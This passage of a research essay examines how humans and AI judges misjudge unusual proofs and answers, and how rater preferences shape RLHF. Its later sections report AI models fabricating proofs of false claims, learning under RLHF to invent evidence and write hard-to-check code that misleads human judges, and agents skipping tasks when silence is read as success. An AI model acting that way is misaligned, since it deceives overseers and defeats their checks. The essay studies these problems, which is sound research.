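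Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. If unfamiliarity to the reviewer were enough to lower a score, proposals from more distant fields should have scored worse. Reviewers may be more critical when they know enough to see a proposal's weaknesses. This suggests that they may judge an idea that is new to everyone differently from one that is new only to them.

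Neither study measured whether reviewers rejected correct work. A grant score reflects how promising and important a project seems, and a journal's decision also depends on how interesting the editors find the results. A careful reviewer could give a novel proposal a low score because such projects often fail, or recommend a novel manuscript while doubting its conclusion. Judging whether a proof is valid is a different task, so both results are weak evidence about how often a proof grader will be wrong.

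### AI models as graders

AI models now grade many proofs because expert time is expensive. Gonzalez and colleagues asked seven of them to grade the same proofs as their human experts. They counted a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 as a pass, and by that standard the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table treats the experts' decisions as correct:

| AI judge | False rejections | False acceptances | c |
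|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.3% | 39.6% | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 9% | 38.0% | −0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 2% | 74.8% | −1.32 |

The approximate figures follow from the judges' overall pass rates. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly rejected a larger share of good proofs than any of the other six judges, but it still accepted about two in five bad ones. All three tend to accept proofs, so over-trust is the larger problem.

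A model that judges proofs can be lenient on average and still be too harsh on certain proofs. In complex analysis, which extends calculus to complex numbers, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 points lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to the models penalising skipped steps that any specialist would take for granted. In algorithms, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were slightly harsher than the experts, by 0.05 and 0.07 points. Gonzalez and colleagues think these models were probably marking down correct methods that differed from examples in their training, but this is a guess, because the study did not measure how much each proof differed from such examples.

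AI judges did not react strongly to advanced methods, even when instructed to penalise them. Under stricter grading rules, the average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell from 0.957 to 0.926, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.883 to 0.866.

The clearest examples of AI judges penalising correct work involve a faulty question. One problem was to prove that a statement about minimum spanning trees, the cheapest ways to connect every point in a network, holds if and only if certain conditions are met. One direction of this claim is false, and some models gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 judged the counterexample valid but awarded 0.75 because the solution refuted the claim instead of proving it. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 0.9 and described the solution's insight as "superior to the flawed problem statement".

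By the study's threshold, DeepSeek-V3's score was a fail and Gemini's was a pass. Both judges took marks off because the solution did not do what the question asked, not because they disbelieved its surprising conclusion. Disbelief would have had the same effect on the score, however, so a person who saw only the 0.75 might conclude that the mathematics was faulty.

The same habit of rewarding the kind of answer a question leads them to expect can also make AI judges accept wrong solutions. Another question asked for a proof of a false statement in algebra, and some models invented properties to make the proof work. Human experts gave these proofs zero, but nearly every AI judge gave them 0.9.

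### When three AI judges must agree

A grading system's rules can also bias it towards rejection. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), three inexpensive AI models judged 1,000 proofs that human experts had already graded. The proofs were for IMO-style problems, and the models saw a reference solution for each problem. Under the strictest rule, a proof passed only if all three models passed it.

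This rule disagreed with the human grade on 121 proofs. In 76 cases the AI judges rejected a proof that the human had passed, and in 45 they accepted one that the human had failed. At first sight, the AI judges seem biased against good proofs. But a majority vote by the same three models on the same proofs gives a different picture:

| Rule | Rejected, though the human passed it | Accepted, though the human failed it | d′ | c |
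|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must pass it | 76 of 341 (22%) | 45 of 659 (7%) | 2.25 | +0.36 |
| At least two must pass it | about 30 of 341 (9%) | about 107 of 659 (16%) | 2.34 | −0.18 |

Changing the voting rule hardly affects the judges' ability to tell good proofs from bad ones, but it shifts them from leaning towards rejection to leaning towards acceptance. The excess rejections therefore come from the voting rule and are not evidence that the models distrust unusual reasoning. On a second collection of 435 proofs, the strict rule rejected an even larger share of the proofs that experts had passed, about 41%.

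Grayzel then had a stronger AI model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of the 121 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. The AI judges had rejected 15 of these proofs, and GPT-5.5's grades matched theirs on 8 and the human's on 7. The judges had accepted the other 25, and GPT-5.5's grades matched theirs on 10 and the human's on 15.

If GPT-5.5 was right, a human had accepted a flawed proof in about half of the apparent false rejections. That would leave about 35 real false rejections among the 76, but because GPT-5.5 checked only 15, the number could plausibly be from 16 to 56. Its verdicts are also doubtful because it is another AI model and may share the judges' tendencies, so a panel of mathematicians would have been more convincing.

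Its explanations often depended on a specific technical point, such as whether an IMO contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The Open Proof Corpus settled the same kind of question with its Wikipedia rule. Two graders can agree that every statement in a proof is true and still disagree about whether the proof should pass.

The marking scale is a simpler explanation for many of the 45 acceptances. The AI judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and 6 was a pass. In 32 of the 45 cases the human had given 4 or 5, so an AI judge that found the proof mostly right had to choose between 1, which was much too low, and 6, which was slightly too high.

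### What a direct test would need

Grayzel's data could have come close to answering the main question if someone had recorded which proofs followed the reference solution and which took another route. A better experiment would start with theorems that have at least two valid proofs, one standard and one unusual. Each proof would be paired with a copy containing one planted error, and the errors would be equally hard to find in the standard and unusual versions.

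The researchers should decide which proofs are valid without relying on the same kind of grader. They could translate the valid proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and have independent readers confirm that the written and Lean versions match. Graders would first describe the proof they expected, then see only the written versions.

Only some graders would have a time limit. If graders without a limit still held unusual proofs to a higher standard, and those proofs were no more likely to be wrong, that would be good evidence of under-trust. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% in the acceptance of correct proofs would take about 200 judgements of each kind of proof, and more if the same people graded many of them.

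Graders would also have to judge separately whether the proof is valid and how many marks it deserves. The existing studies mostly collect a single verdict, so there is no way to tell a grader who doubts an unusual proof from one who thinks it is valid but marks it down anyway.

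## When doubting an odd-looking answer is reasonable

A judge who marks down an answer for looking strange may be treating its strangeness as a warning sign. The argument that this is good judgement and not bias has three premises:

1. Answers that look strange are wrong more often than answers that look ordinary.
2. The judge cannot check the answer, and so has to go by how it looks.
3. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm than missing a right one.

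If all three are true, the judge should trust strange answers less. But the argument doesn't show how much less, and a judge who is right to lower their trust can still lower it far too much.

### How much oddness should count

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct, and half of the 100 wrong ones look odd. How much the judge should worry about an odd answer depends on how many correct answers look odd too:

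| | 10% of correct answers look odd | 40% of correct answers look odd |
|---|---|---|
| Odd and correct | 90 | 360 |
| Odd and wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that an odd answer is correct | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Chance that an ordinary-looking answer is correct | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Bayes' theorem gives the same results. It is simplest in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, set out this form for doctors interpreting tests. Applied to odd answers, it is:

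odds after noticing the oddness = odds before × (share of correct answers that look odd ÷ share of wrong answers that look odd)

The odds start at 9 to 1. The judge multiplies them by 0.2 in the first case, which gives 1.8 to 1, and by 0.8 in the second, which gives 7.2 to 1.

Whether to accept the answer also depends on what is at stake. Suppose accepting a correct answer gains one unit, accepting a wrong one loses four and rejecting an answer changes nothing. Accepting then pays only if the answer has more than a 0.8 chance of being correct. This is an instance of a rule that Pauker and Kassirer devised for medical treatment almost 50 years ago:

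threshold = 1 ÷ (r + 1)

Here r is the harm from wrongly holding back divided by the harm from wrongly going ahead, or 1/4 in this example. The same judge should therefore reject odd answers in the first case and accept them in the second. With these stakes and this accuracy, the judge should reject an answer for looking odd only if oddness is more than 2.25 times as common among wrong answers as among correct ones.

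A judge who follows this rule in the first case rejects 90 correct answers. These are false rejections, but they are not under-trust. The judge also accepts 50 wrong answers that look ordinary, so even when oddness is a useful clue, it is a poor substitute for checking.

### Whether improbable text is worse

Researchers can measure one kind of oddness by typicality, a text's probability under a language model trained only to predict text. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 passages with a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2, an early language model. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. The least probable passages were gibberish, while the most probable ones were repetitive. For example, the model's most probable continuation of an article about an American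 football team soon began copying the article's opening.

Readers would rarely see the repetitive kind, because fewer than 0.5% of the passages GPT-2 produced by ordinary sampling were that probable. Among the rest, less probable text was worse on average, which is consistent with the first premise.

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) explains why the best text is not the most probable. Human writing contains a certain amount of surprise, and text that people rate highly tends to contain about the average amount expected under the language model. This pattern may not hold for today's chatbots, because developers have trained them to produce only text that a reward model scores highly (*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, 2024).

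Low ratings also don't prove that a text is defective. Gibberish deserves a low rating, but raters who disliked unusual phrasing would give good text low ratings too.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, checked whether less predictable stories had actual defects. They first tried to get a small model to write such stories. Asking for an improbable story had no effect, but raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, worked, as did selecting the less predictable of the model's ordinary stories. They then scored eight pairs of stories for coherence without knowing which story in each pair was less predictable. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5, compared with one of the more predictable ones. All three had breaks in logic, such as an inherited debt that turned into a thriving business.

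Nik Khah and Bahreini conclude that a judge who seems to penalise unpredictability may be penalising incoherence, and would be right to. But their counts suggest that unpredictability is a fairly weak sign of a poor story. Five of the 12 sound stories were the less predictable of their pair, as were 3 of the 4 poor ones, so unpredictability was 1.8 times as common among the poor stories. That is below the 2.25 that the judge in the example needs. Sixteen stories are far too few to establish the true ratio, especially as half came from pairs chosen for being extreme.

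The relationship can reverse when the text is less extreme. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) used 28 models to study continuations of short stories and found that less predictable continuations scored slightly higher for quality. The average correlations, between 0.07 and 0.11, explain only about 1% of the variation in scores. In about a third of the comparisons, quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of unpredictability. The scores came from an AI model trained on experts' preferences. Readers also want surprises from fiction that they don't want from a tax calculation.

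The first premise is therefore well supported for text so improbable that it is incoherent, but the evidence is weak and mixed for text that is merely unusual.

### Improbable answers and false answers

None of these studies measured whether factual answers were true. Typicality is a poor guide to truth, because a language model learns what people tend to write. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that nothing in the basic training objective refers to the world, so a plausible falsehood can have a higher probability than a true but unexpected discovery.

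A better warning sign is an answer that changes when the judge asks again. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of asking a model which protein the drug sotorasib targets. If the model names different proteins on different attempts, it may well be guessing.

Variation in wording alone is much less worrying. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that a model can be uncertain between two different answers or only between two ways of writing the same one, such as "Paris" and "paris". It also cites evidence that models sometimes give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge, so a consistent answer can still be wrong.

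### Habits learned from weaker models

People who learned to distrust odd answers from older AI systems may have been right at the time. But the right response changes as systems improve, even if oddness stays five times as common among wrong answers as among correct ones:

| Share of all answers that are correct | Chance that an odd answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.79 |
| 96% | 0.83 |
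| 98% | 0.91 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the judge should stop rejecting odd answers once the system is right slightly more than 95% of the time.

The link between oddness and error may also have weakened. The evidence that improbable text is often defective comes from GPT-2 and a model with 7 billion parameters, both far weaker than the leading models of 2026. If newer models rarely produce broken text, a larger share of their odd answers may be correct answers that use an unfamiliar method. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

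Accuracy also depends on the task. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, experts passed only about two-thirds of the AI proofs. At that rate, a judge with a threshold of 0.8 shouldn't accept a typical proof without checking it, however ordinary it looks. The best models have improved since, but a judge still needs an accuracy figure for the system and task at hand.

People can change their habits if they see results. During Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, teams got better at choosing the right answer when their two AI teammates disagreed, from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. They were worse at deciding when to stop an AI teammate from answering alone. In games of 20 questions, 18% of these decisions came too early, by almost ten questions on average. A judge who rejects every odd answer has a similar problem, because they may never find out how many were right.

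### When the judge can check

The second premise is sometimes true only because someone decided not to spend time or money on checking. The contractors who struggled with the unreadable solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' study had 45 seconds for each one.

Even a mediocre check can change the decision. The odd answer has a 0.64 chance of being correct, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. If it passes a check that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, its odds rise to about 4 to 1, just over the threshold. Passing a better check, which accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, would raise the odds to 34 to 1, or a chance of 0.97. The odd answer would then be more likely to be correct than an unchecked ordinary-looking one. Both results depend on the check being as reliable for odd answers as for ordinary ones, which may not be true when a person reads an unfamiliar argument.

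In this example, a perfect check would let the judge use the 90 correct answers among the 140 odd ones and reject the other 50, for an average gain of 0.64 units per odd answer. Rejecting them all unchecked makes sense only if the effort of checking outweighs that gain.

### What rejection costs

People often find it hard to put numbers on the harm from each kind of mistake. Nixon and colleagues suggest working backwards from the probability that the answer is correct. If that probability is 0.64, rejecting the answer is right only if the harm from accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.8 times the benefit of accepting a correct one. At 0.88, the harm would have to be more than 7.2 times the benefit.

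The third premise can also be false, because the rejected answer might have helped someone. In breast screening, acting on a mistaken AI warning means more tests for a healthy woman, but dismissing a correct one can leave a cancer untreated. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 5.7 without it. About as many women were called back for more tests with AI (37.4 per 1,000) as without it (38.3). The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that refusing such help would leave about one more cancer undetected per 1,000 women screened.

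A warning that seems false at first may also be meaningful. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study of women with dense breasts whom radiologists had cleared but AI had flagged. More than 19 per 1,000 developed cancer within five years, a higher rate than among women whom both had cleared. The researchers suggest that the AI may have detected hidden cancers or early changes. But about 98% of the flagged women did not develop cancer in that time, so the finding supports closer monitoring but not treating every warning as a diagnosis.

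The person deciding whether to follow an AI may also face different consequences from the people affected by the decision. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker whose evaluators penalise visible reliance on AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time, and being seen to follow it is as bad for her as a 15-point loss of accuracy, she will keep her own answer whenever she is more than 65% sure of it. Between 65% and 80%, the AI's answer is more likely to be right than hers. Keeping her own answer in that range may be sensible for her career, but a patient who depends on it would be better off if she switched.

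### Systems that learn what wins approval

The calculations so far assume that a fixed share of wrong answers look odd, but training can change that share. If developers reward a system for answers that judges approve, the system may learn to produce answers those judges don't question, even when they are wrong.

Suppose judges learn that odd answers are often brilliant and begin to accept them without asking for reasons they can check. They still check ordinary-looking answers, so they now approve wrong answers mainly when those look odd, and training on their approval encourages wrong answers of that kind. In the case where 360 correct answers look odd, the chance that an odd answer is correct starts at 0.88, which is high enough to justify trusting it. If training makes all 100 wrong answers look odd as well, that chance falls to 0.78, below the threshold.

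This is a good argument for continuing to ask for reasons that can be checked, but a weaker one for penalising oddness, because systems can exploit that penalty too. If judges reject whatever looks strange, training favours wrong answers that look normal. Once only 10% of wrong answers look odd, the same share as for correct answers in the first case, an odd answer is as likely to be correct as any other.

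Existing incentives seem to favour errors that look normal. *Concept Tokens* (2026) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and testing reward plausible guesses over admissions of uncertainty. Sui cites a finding that reward models favour answers that express confidence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, so judges may also miss these errors.

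Asking for specific evidence is a better defence than judging an answer by how it looks. In Gor and colleagues' tournament, teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited particular clues from the question. The researchers did not vary the explanations experimentally, so the difference may partly reflect easier questions or better AI agents.

### A test for a mistaken discount

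A discount for oddness is a mistake if it is larger than the evidence supports, or if it persists after the judge has a reliable check. To measure its size, researchers can ask judges how likely each answer is to be correct and calculate:

discount = odds the judge gives ordinary-looking answers ÷ odds the judge gives odd ones

They can then compare this with the same ratio based on how often the answers were correct. The justified discount is 9 in the first case above and 1.5 in the second. If a judge in the second case accurately estimated the chance that ordinary answers were correct but gave odd ones only a 60% chance, the judge's discount would be 7.2, almost five times the justified one.

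Many studies record only whether the judge accepted an answer. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a method for such data, developed for decisions such as loans and police searches. If judges accept cases from one group less often, and the accepted cases from that group turn out well more often, the judges are holding that group to a higher standard. The judge in the opening section's worked example accepted unfamiliar answers less often than familiar ones, but 90% of the unfamiliar answers accepted were correct, compared with 88.6% of the familiar ones, so that judge held unfamiliar answers to a higher standard.

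A Swedish breast-screening trial with almost 55,000 women shows a much larger gap. Two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram, and a panel discussed every case that any of them had flagged. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared the panel's decisions:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women called back | Women called back who had cancer |
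|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Two radiologists only | 57.2% | 2.5% |

By Gaebler and Goel's test, the panel held AI warnings to a higher standard. But the test assumes, roughly, that good and bad cases are equally hard to tell apart in both groups. If most of the AI's warnings were obviously false and a few obviously showed cancer, a panel with a single standard could produce the same pattern. The researchers also acknowledge, in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the AI may have flagged signs that radiologists find harder to see. They planned to count the cancers that appeared later among women the panel had not called back, which would better show whether the panel dismissed too many AI warnings.

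If judges discount odd-looking answers too much, the next step is to find out why. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, warn that researchers can mistake false beliefs about a group for dislike of it. Fewer than 7% of the economics papers on discrimination that they reviewed considered inaccurate beliefs. To distinguish the two causes, researchers could show judges how often odd-looking answers had been correct. Judges who had underestimated that rate should then discount such answers less, while those who disliked them might not.

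The second part of the test applies to a single answer. Suppose the answer with a 0.64 chance of being correct passes the better check described above, and the judge knows how reliable that check is. Rejecting the answer is then a mistake unless the harm from accepting a wrong answer is more than 34 times the benefit of accepting a correct one. Refusing to run the check can also be a mistake if its expected benefit outweighs the effort it takes.

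The check must also cover what the person doubts. If Lean verifies a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but it may not match the statement the reader cares about. A reader who hasn't compared the two still has a reason to hesitate. Once the reader has confirmed that they match, rejecting the proof as invalid because its method looks strange is under-trust.

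## What the penalty does to reward signals

A rater who rejects a correct answer because it looks strange can do more harm than a user who does the same, because the rating helps train an AI system. The reward model may learn to give low scores to all similar-looking answers. Training then makes the system less likely to produce them for anyone, including people who would have accepted them.

### How a taste for typical text enters training

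Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe this process with a simple model. They assume that raters reward an answer for its true value and also for its typicality, which is its probability under a model trained only to predict text (the base model):

reward = true value + α × log(base probability)

The number α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. If α is zero, only the true value counts.

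RLHF usually does more than maximise the reward. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that the system doesn't drift into nonsense that happens to score well. With β for the weight of this penalty, training maximises:

average reward − β × average of log(trained probability ÷ base probability)

At the maximum, the quantity "reward − β × log(trained probability ÷ base probability)" is the same for every answer. If one answer had a higher figure than another, moving a little probability towards it would raise the total. Solving for the trained probability gives:

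trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Replacing the reward with its two parts gives the main result:

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true value ÷ β)

If α is zero, the exponent is 1 and equally good answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model. Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

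Suppose two solutions are equally good, but the base model produces the conventional one nine times as often as the unusual one. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. The unusual solution's share falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

The unusual solution in this example can still become the more likely of the two if its true value is higher by more than 4.4β. If raters had no preference for typical text, the threshold would be 2.2β, so the preference doubles the advantage the unusual solution needs.

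### Whether raters prefer typical text

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They calculated how probable each response was under two base models and checked whether the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

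The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the gap in typicality was one standard deviation, the more typical response won about 59% of the time. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

These estimates do not fit directly into the formula above, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. For two answers of 200 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole text. With a β of 0.1, odds of 9 to 1 would become only 9.6 to 1, but with a β of 0.001 they would become about 4,700 to 1. The same preference among raters can therefore have little effect or a very large one, depending on how closely training holds the system to the base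 model.

The matched pairs show that typicality breaks ties between answers that raters considered equally correct. They do not show that raters prefer a familiar wrong answer to an unfamiliar correct one, because the test excluded pairs whose correctness ratings differed. Testing that would require comparing the weight raters give to typicality with the weight they give to correctness.

The typical responses may also have been better in ways that a correctness rating misses, such as being clearer or more complete. But the matching could hide some under-trust. If raters gave a correct answer a low correctness rating because it looked odd, the test would have paired it with an answer that really was less correct, or left it out.

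Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and used five base models to measure typicality. The preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets lack separate correctness ratings, so the preferred responses may simply have been more accurate. In one dataset, the preferences also came from GPT-4 rather than people.

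Trained systems repeat themselves. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it told the same joke about a flat tyre each time. Raters' preferences are one cause, but learning to imitate example answers can also narrow a model's output. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small models through training and measured how predictable their stories were to a base model from the other family. Compared with the start of training, one family's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after the model learned to imitate example answers, and 24.0% less surprising after later preference training. The figures for the other family were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, imitation caused all of the narrowing, although the stories did become still more predictable to each family's own trained model after preference training.

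### How a worse method can earn more

A tie-breaker does little harm if the answers really are tied. Under-trust does more harm when it makes a worse method score higher than a better one. The opening section's invented judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones when they looked familiar, but only 60% and 20% when they looked unfamiliar. Suppose a system can use a familiar method that solves 60% of problems or an unfamiliar one that solves 80%, and earns one point for each answer the judge accepts:

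| Per 100 problems | Familiar method | Unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 80 |
| Correct and accepted | 54 | 48 |
| Correct but rejected | 6 | 32 |
| Wrong but accepted | 20 | 4 |
| Average reward | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Training favours the familiar method, even though it solves fewer problems. Even a perfect unfamiliar method would receive a reward of only 0.60. Because the judge accepts half of the familiar method's wrong answers, a familiar method that solved just over 5% of problems would receive a higher reward than the unfamiliar method that solves 80%.

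A system that starts by using each method half the time solves 70% of problems. With a β of 0.1 and a reward model that has learned only these average rewards, training would make the familiar method about nine times as common as the unfamiliar one, and accuracy would fall to 62%. If the reward were instead each method's true accuracy, the unfamiliar method would become about seven times as common as the familiar one, and accuracy would rise to about 78%.

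The harm comes from judging the two methods by different standards, not from strictness. If the judge applied the same acceptance rates to both, the unfamiliar method, which is the better one, would receive the higher reward. With the lenient rates, it would receive 0.82 and the familiar method 0.74. With the strict rates, they would receive 0.52 and 0.44.

The example simplifies RLHF, in which raters usually compare two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. Its acceptance rates are invented, and the evidence so far does not establish how large the gap is for real judges. But the example shows that a gap of this size can do far more damage in training than in a single decision.

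### Hiding faults and overexplaining

Raters often see only part of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF then rewards. They assume that the judge forms beliefs about the unseen part and prefers whichever behaviour seems better on average under those beliefs. Training therefore increases the apparent value of the system's behaviour, which can differ from its true value:

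apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

The overestimate is the average amount by which the judge rates behaviour too highly, and the underestimate is the average amount by which the judge rates it too low. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the best possible behaviour:

- Deceptive inflation: the overestimate and the apparent value are both higher.
- Overjustification: the underestimate is lower, but so is the true value.

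Their theorem shows that when the behaviour that looks best to the judge is not actually the best, a system trained to look best must commit at least one of the two failures. The behaviour that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best behaviour, so the gap between its apparent and true values is larger. By the equation above, that can happen only if the overestimate is higher or the underestimate is lower.

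The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that developers have unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value. Real training only roughly meets these conditions, so the theorem identifies an incentive but does not predict how often either failure will happen.

Under-trust encourages a failure called overjustification. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs a software package, and the judge sees only a log of messages. A successful installation normally leaves no message, so a sceptical judge may suspect that the agent skipped it. The agent can produce a long, detailed log as proof, but the judge would rather not read it.

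Suppose a quiet, successful installation is worth 10 points, a skipped one is worth nothing, and a detailed log subtracts 3 points. If the judge sees no message and estimates a 50% chance that the installation succeeded, it gives the quiet installation 5 points and the logged one 7. Training therefore favours the detailed log, and every task loses 3 points because the judge needs the log to confirm success. The loss disappears if the judge's estimate rises above 70%.

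Too much trust causes the opposite problem. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of this example, the agent learned to skip the installation when the judge believed that silence meant success 90% of the time, and to produce the detailed log when the judge put that figure at 10%.

The two-method example involves both failures if the judge's acceptance rate counts as an estimate of value. Switching from the unfamiliar method to the familiar one raises the overestimate from 0.04 to 0.20 and lowers the underestimate from 0.32 to 0.06. The system becomes less accurate by using a method the judge understands, and the judge accepts more of its wrong answers.

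A longer explanation may be worth the added length if the judge would otherwise reject a correct answer. Similarly, a model that gives up some accuracy to be more legible (the "legibility tax") can be more useful than a more accurate model. The longer explanation is overjustification when the judge could have trusted the shorter answer.

### Evidence that training misleads raters

The best-known experiment on how RLHF affects human judges points to over-trust. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They asked 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences and one on judgements of similar answers.

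| Experiment | Change in human approval (percentage points) | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. Wen and colleagues found that the question-answering models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, but the students approved more of them. This suggests that people do not always reject work they find hard to follow, at least if they can run it and it passes their tests.

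A later reproduction by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on how much of this applies to ordinary RLHF. They found what they consider major bugs in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model received only the first 482 or so. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. As a result, the model often had to guess, and the reward model could only score how convincing the guess sounded.

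Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose significantly along with the reward. When they put the missing text problem back into the new set-up, accuracy was much lower, but it did not fall during training the way it had in the original experiment. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference.

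Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the other two experiments or ask people to judge the new answers. Wen replied that many companies also have to shorten texts, and that withholding the story was meant to imitate raters with no time to read long sources. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about RLHF when neither the system nor the source of its rewards can check the facts than about typical RLHF. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

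*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

Over-trust in these experiments doesn't rule out under-trust of unfamiliar answers. The judge in the two-method example makes both errors, and a reward model trained on that judge's decisions would learn both.

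### What automatic checks change

When a problem has a known answer, developers can avoid relying on human taste by having a program check the final answer, as Kirchner and colleagues did. But the program can also reject a correct answer because it is written in an unfamiliar form. For example, it might accept "2 < x < 5" but reject "all numbers between 2 and 5, not including either".

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a checker marks correct answers wrong. They had a model answer each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times and marked the answers with a widely used checker. Of the 226,000 answers in the required format that the checker marked wrong, two AI models judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of these by hand and found that the AI models had misjudged one.

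The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not all answers. The model gave about a million answers, so the checker probably rejected roughly a tenth of the correct ones. The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

These false rejections can teach a system to avoid correct answers. In a common training method, the system writes several answers to each problem, and the training signal for each answer is:

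(score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose three of eight answers are correct, but the checker accepts only one. That answer gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training makes the two rejected correct answers less likely. With an accurate checker, all three would have received +1.29. If the checker rejected all three, all eight answers would get zero and the system would learn nothing from the problem. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer for about half of the problems early in training, but every answer was actually wrong for only about 35% of them.

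Automatic checks also leave the reasoning unsupervised. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct final answers and a required layout, partly because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Accuracy on a US mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

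For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. If the intended language is English and 180 of 200 words are in English, the solution earns an extra 0.9. DeepSeek reports that the added reward slightly reduced performance, with a small loss in coding and little change in mathematics.

This loss is much smaller than the legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, but the reward also improves legibility less, since reasoning can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow. Developers can choose the size of this reward, unlike that of raters' hidden preference for typical text. If a correct answer earns 1 point, they can keep the language reward small enough that a wrong answer in perfect English cannot score higher than a correct one in mixed languages. The reward also doesn't penalise unusual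 ideas, as long as the words are in the right language.

Even without human judges, some languages and styles remain more likely than others. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as training with automatic rewards continued, models' reasoning returned to the language that dominated their original training data, and performance in less common languages fell sharply. Speakers of those languages may then receive reasoning they cannot read, so they may be unable to check a correct answer.

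### Whether model judges share the preference

Reward models and AI judges now make many of the comparisons that human raters used to make. They could copy people's preference for typical text or have different preferences.

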